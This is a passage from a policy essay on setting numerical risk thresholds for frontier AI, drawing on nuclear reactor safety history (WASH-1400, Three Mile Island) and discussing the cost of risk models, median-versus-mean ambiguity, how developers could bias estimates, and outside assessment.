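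New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them choose how to estimate risk. It also requires them to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and these reports could eventually provide better data for pathway models.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Building on these frameworks made the laws practical, since developers already did much of what they require, but it also left regulators with thresholds that have no numbers.

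More demanding rules are under discussion. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities and backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It has also proposed thresholds that would apply to every leading developer. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), that proposal leaves open the exact thresholds and how a developer would pass the safety check.

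### Did imperfect numbers make nuclear power safer?

Supporters of quantitative models, including SaferAI, argue that numerical estimates can improve oversight long before they are accurate. Their main example is nuclear power. Until the mid-1960s, US regulators relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. Experts then realized that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators could no longer rule out a disaster, so they had to argue that one was unlikely, which required estimating its probability.

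The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or once every two centuries across a hundred reactors. Its summary compared the danger to the public with that of meteorites, and critics objected that the study made uncertain figures look solid.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods and recommended using them more widely. But the group found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and couldn't say whether the overall risk estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating that estimate as reliable.

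Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk, and the accident combined the two.

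The study was therefore better at identifying the sources of danger than at estimating its size. US power reactors had run for a combined few hundred years by 1979, so the study's estimate implied about a 2% chance that a core would have melted by then. The one accident doesn't support that estimate, though it can't prove that the estimate was too low.

The commission did not set numerical goals until 1986, when it decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans' risk from other accidents was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. Regulators also came to use a benchmark of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, which is easier to assess because it doesn't require predicting how many people would be hurt. This benchmark is a proxy for the main goal, much as a capability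 threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold.

This history supports a limited version of the claim. Writing down the assumptions let the Lewis group find specific faults, and splitting the accident into parts revealed a danger regulators had neglected. But having the numbers didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and the commission took another seven years to adopt its goals. The benefits also depended on a regulator that could demand information from every plant and order changes.

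The numbers in a model of AI misuse are harder to improve than those in a model of reactor safety. Engineers had failure records for thousands of pumps and valves, and a reactor stays much the same for decades, so what they learn about a valve remains useful. AI models change within months. Attackers also adapt to defenses, as critics of the US government's bioterrorism model pointed out.

Reactor analysts also had to use judgment about human error and events that disable several systems at once, so the contrast is only partial. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire disabled many safety systems together, which analysts would not have predicted from records of individual pump failures.

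The nuclear precedent is most useful for common cybercrimes such as phishing and ransomware. These attacks happen every day, so analysts can compare a model's parts with new data and correct them. For an engineered epidemic, they might wait decades for the first observation. A model could still expose hidden assumptions, but analysts would mostly be unable to make the gradual corrections that made nuclear estimates more useful.

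### Cost, speed and false precision

SaferAI reports that the one scenario it put to human experts cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, nine scenarios would cost about $90,000, far less than the $1.9 million Active Site trial. A large developer could therefore probably afford to build pathway models, but it might not have enough time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart, so a developer that started from scratch for each version would barely finish one scenario before the next release.

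With a quantitative model, a developer can assess a new AI system by looking up its benchmark scores on the curves that SaferAI's experts have already supplied, unless the system is too capable for the benchmarks. This fits the advice in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power and recommends doing risk management work before the final training run to reduce the burden. A direct estimate is quicker to set up, but experts have to reassess the whole risk for every release.

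A quick calculation can seem more precise than it is. Suppose a regulator limits the chance of some catastrophe to 1% a year, and a developer's median estimate is 0.4%, with a 90% interval from 0.04% to 4%. The median is well below the limit, but if the uncertainty is lognormal, there is about a 26% chance that the true risk is above 1%, and the mean estimate is about 1.07%. Whether the developer meets the limit therefore depends on whether the rule uses the median or the mean.

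A risk threshold therefore has to specify which figure it applies to. A regulator worried about expected harm should use the average, and one that wants high confidence could require a 95% chance that the risk is below the limit. Otherwise, a developer can report whichever figure is lower. Labels like "low" don't solve this problem, because a company that uses them may be relying on the median without saying so.

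### Who can check the answer, and who can bend it

A developer that wants a low estimate can get one from a pathway model without making any single unreasonable assumption. If the model multiplies ten factors and the developer sets each one 20% too low, the result falls by almost 90%. Each choice might look defensible, especially where the evidence allows a tenfold range.

The choice of experts allows similar freedom. Virologists expected far more novices to succeed in the Active Site trial than superforecasters did, so someone who knew these tendencies could influence the answer by choosing the panel. With a direct estimate, the choice of panel and the wording of the question may be enough to influence the answer, and outsiders would have few intermediate figures to challenge.

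Experiments can mislead as well. A trial with a very hard task and few participants will probably find no significant uplift, whatever the AI can do. Red-teamers given only two days or poor tools will report fewer dangerous results. An organization that wants biosecurity funding could inflate the measured uplift by choosing a task that suits AI or by giving the comparison group unusually weak resources.

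Pathway models make some of this easier to detect. If a developer keeps the same structure from one release to the next, it has to explain any change in an assumption. Changes are harder to trace when thresholds are set in words. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0 in February 2026, and one revision, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show how the wording changed, but outsiders can't see whether staff now interpret "significantly" more strictly or more loosely than they did in the spring.

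The best protection is to settle the important choices before anyone knows the answer. A developer could name the panel, the questions, the comparison tools and the result that would trigger safeguards, as Active Site did when it registered its main outcome in advance. The developer could also let an outside body make those choices. Neither step requires a pathway model, and both would improve direct estimates too.

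Outsiders also need access to the evidence. Anthropic (2026) removes some details from its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with its staff, its board and the trust that helps govern the company. This precaution is reasonable, but it requires the public to trust people with ties to the company. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, and Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

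OpenAI has begun letting outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants and includes rules on conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. The assessors' work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The same arrangement could let an assessor inspect an uplift estimate, including expert answers and test results too sensitive to publish.
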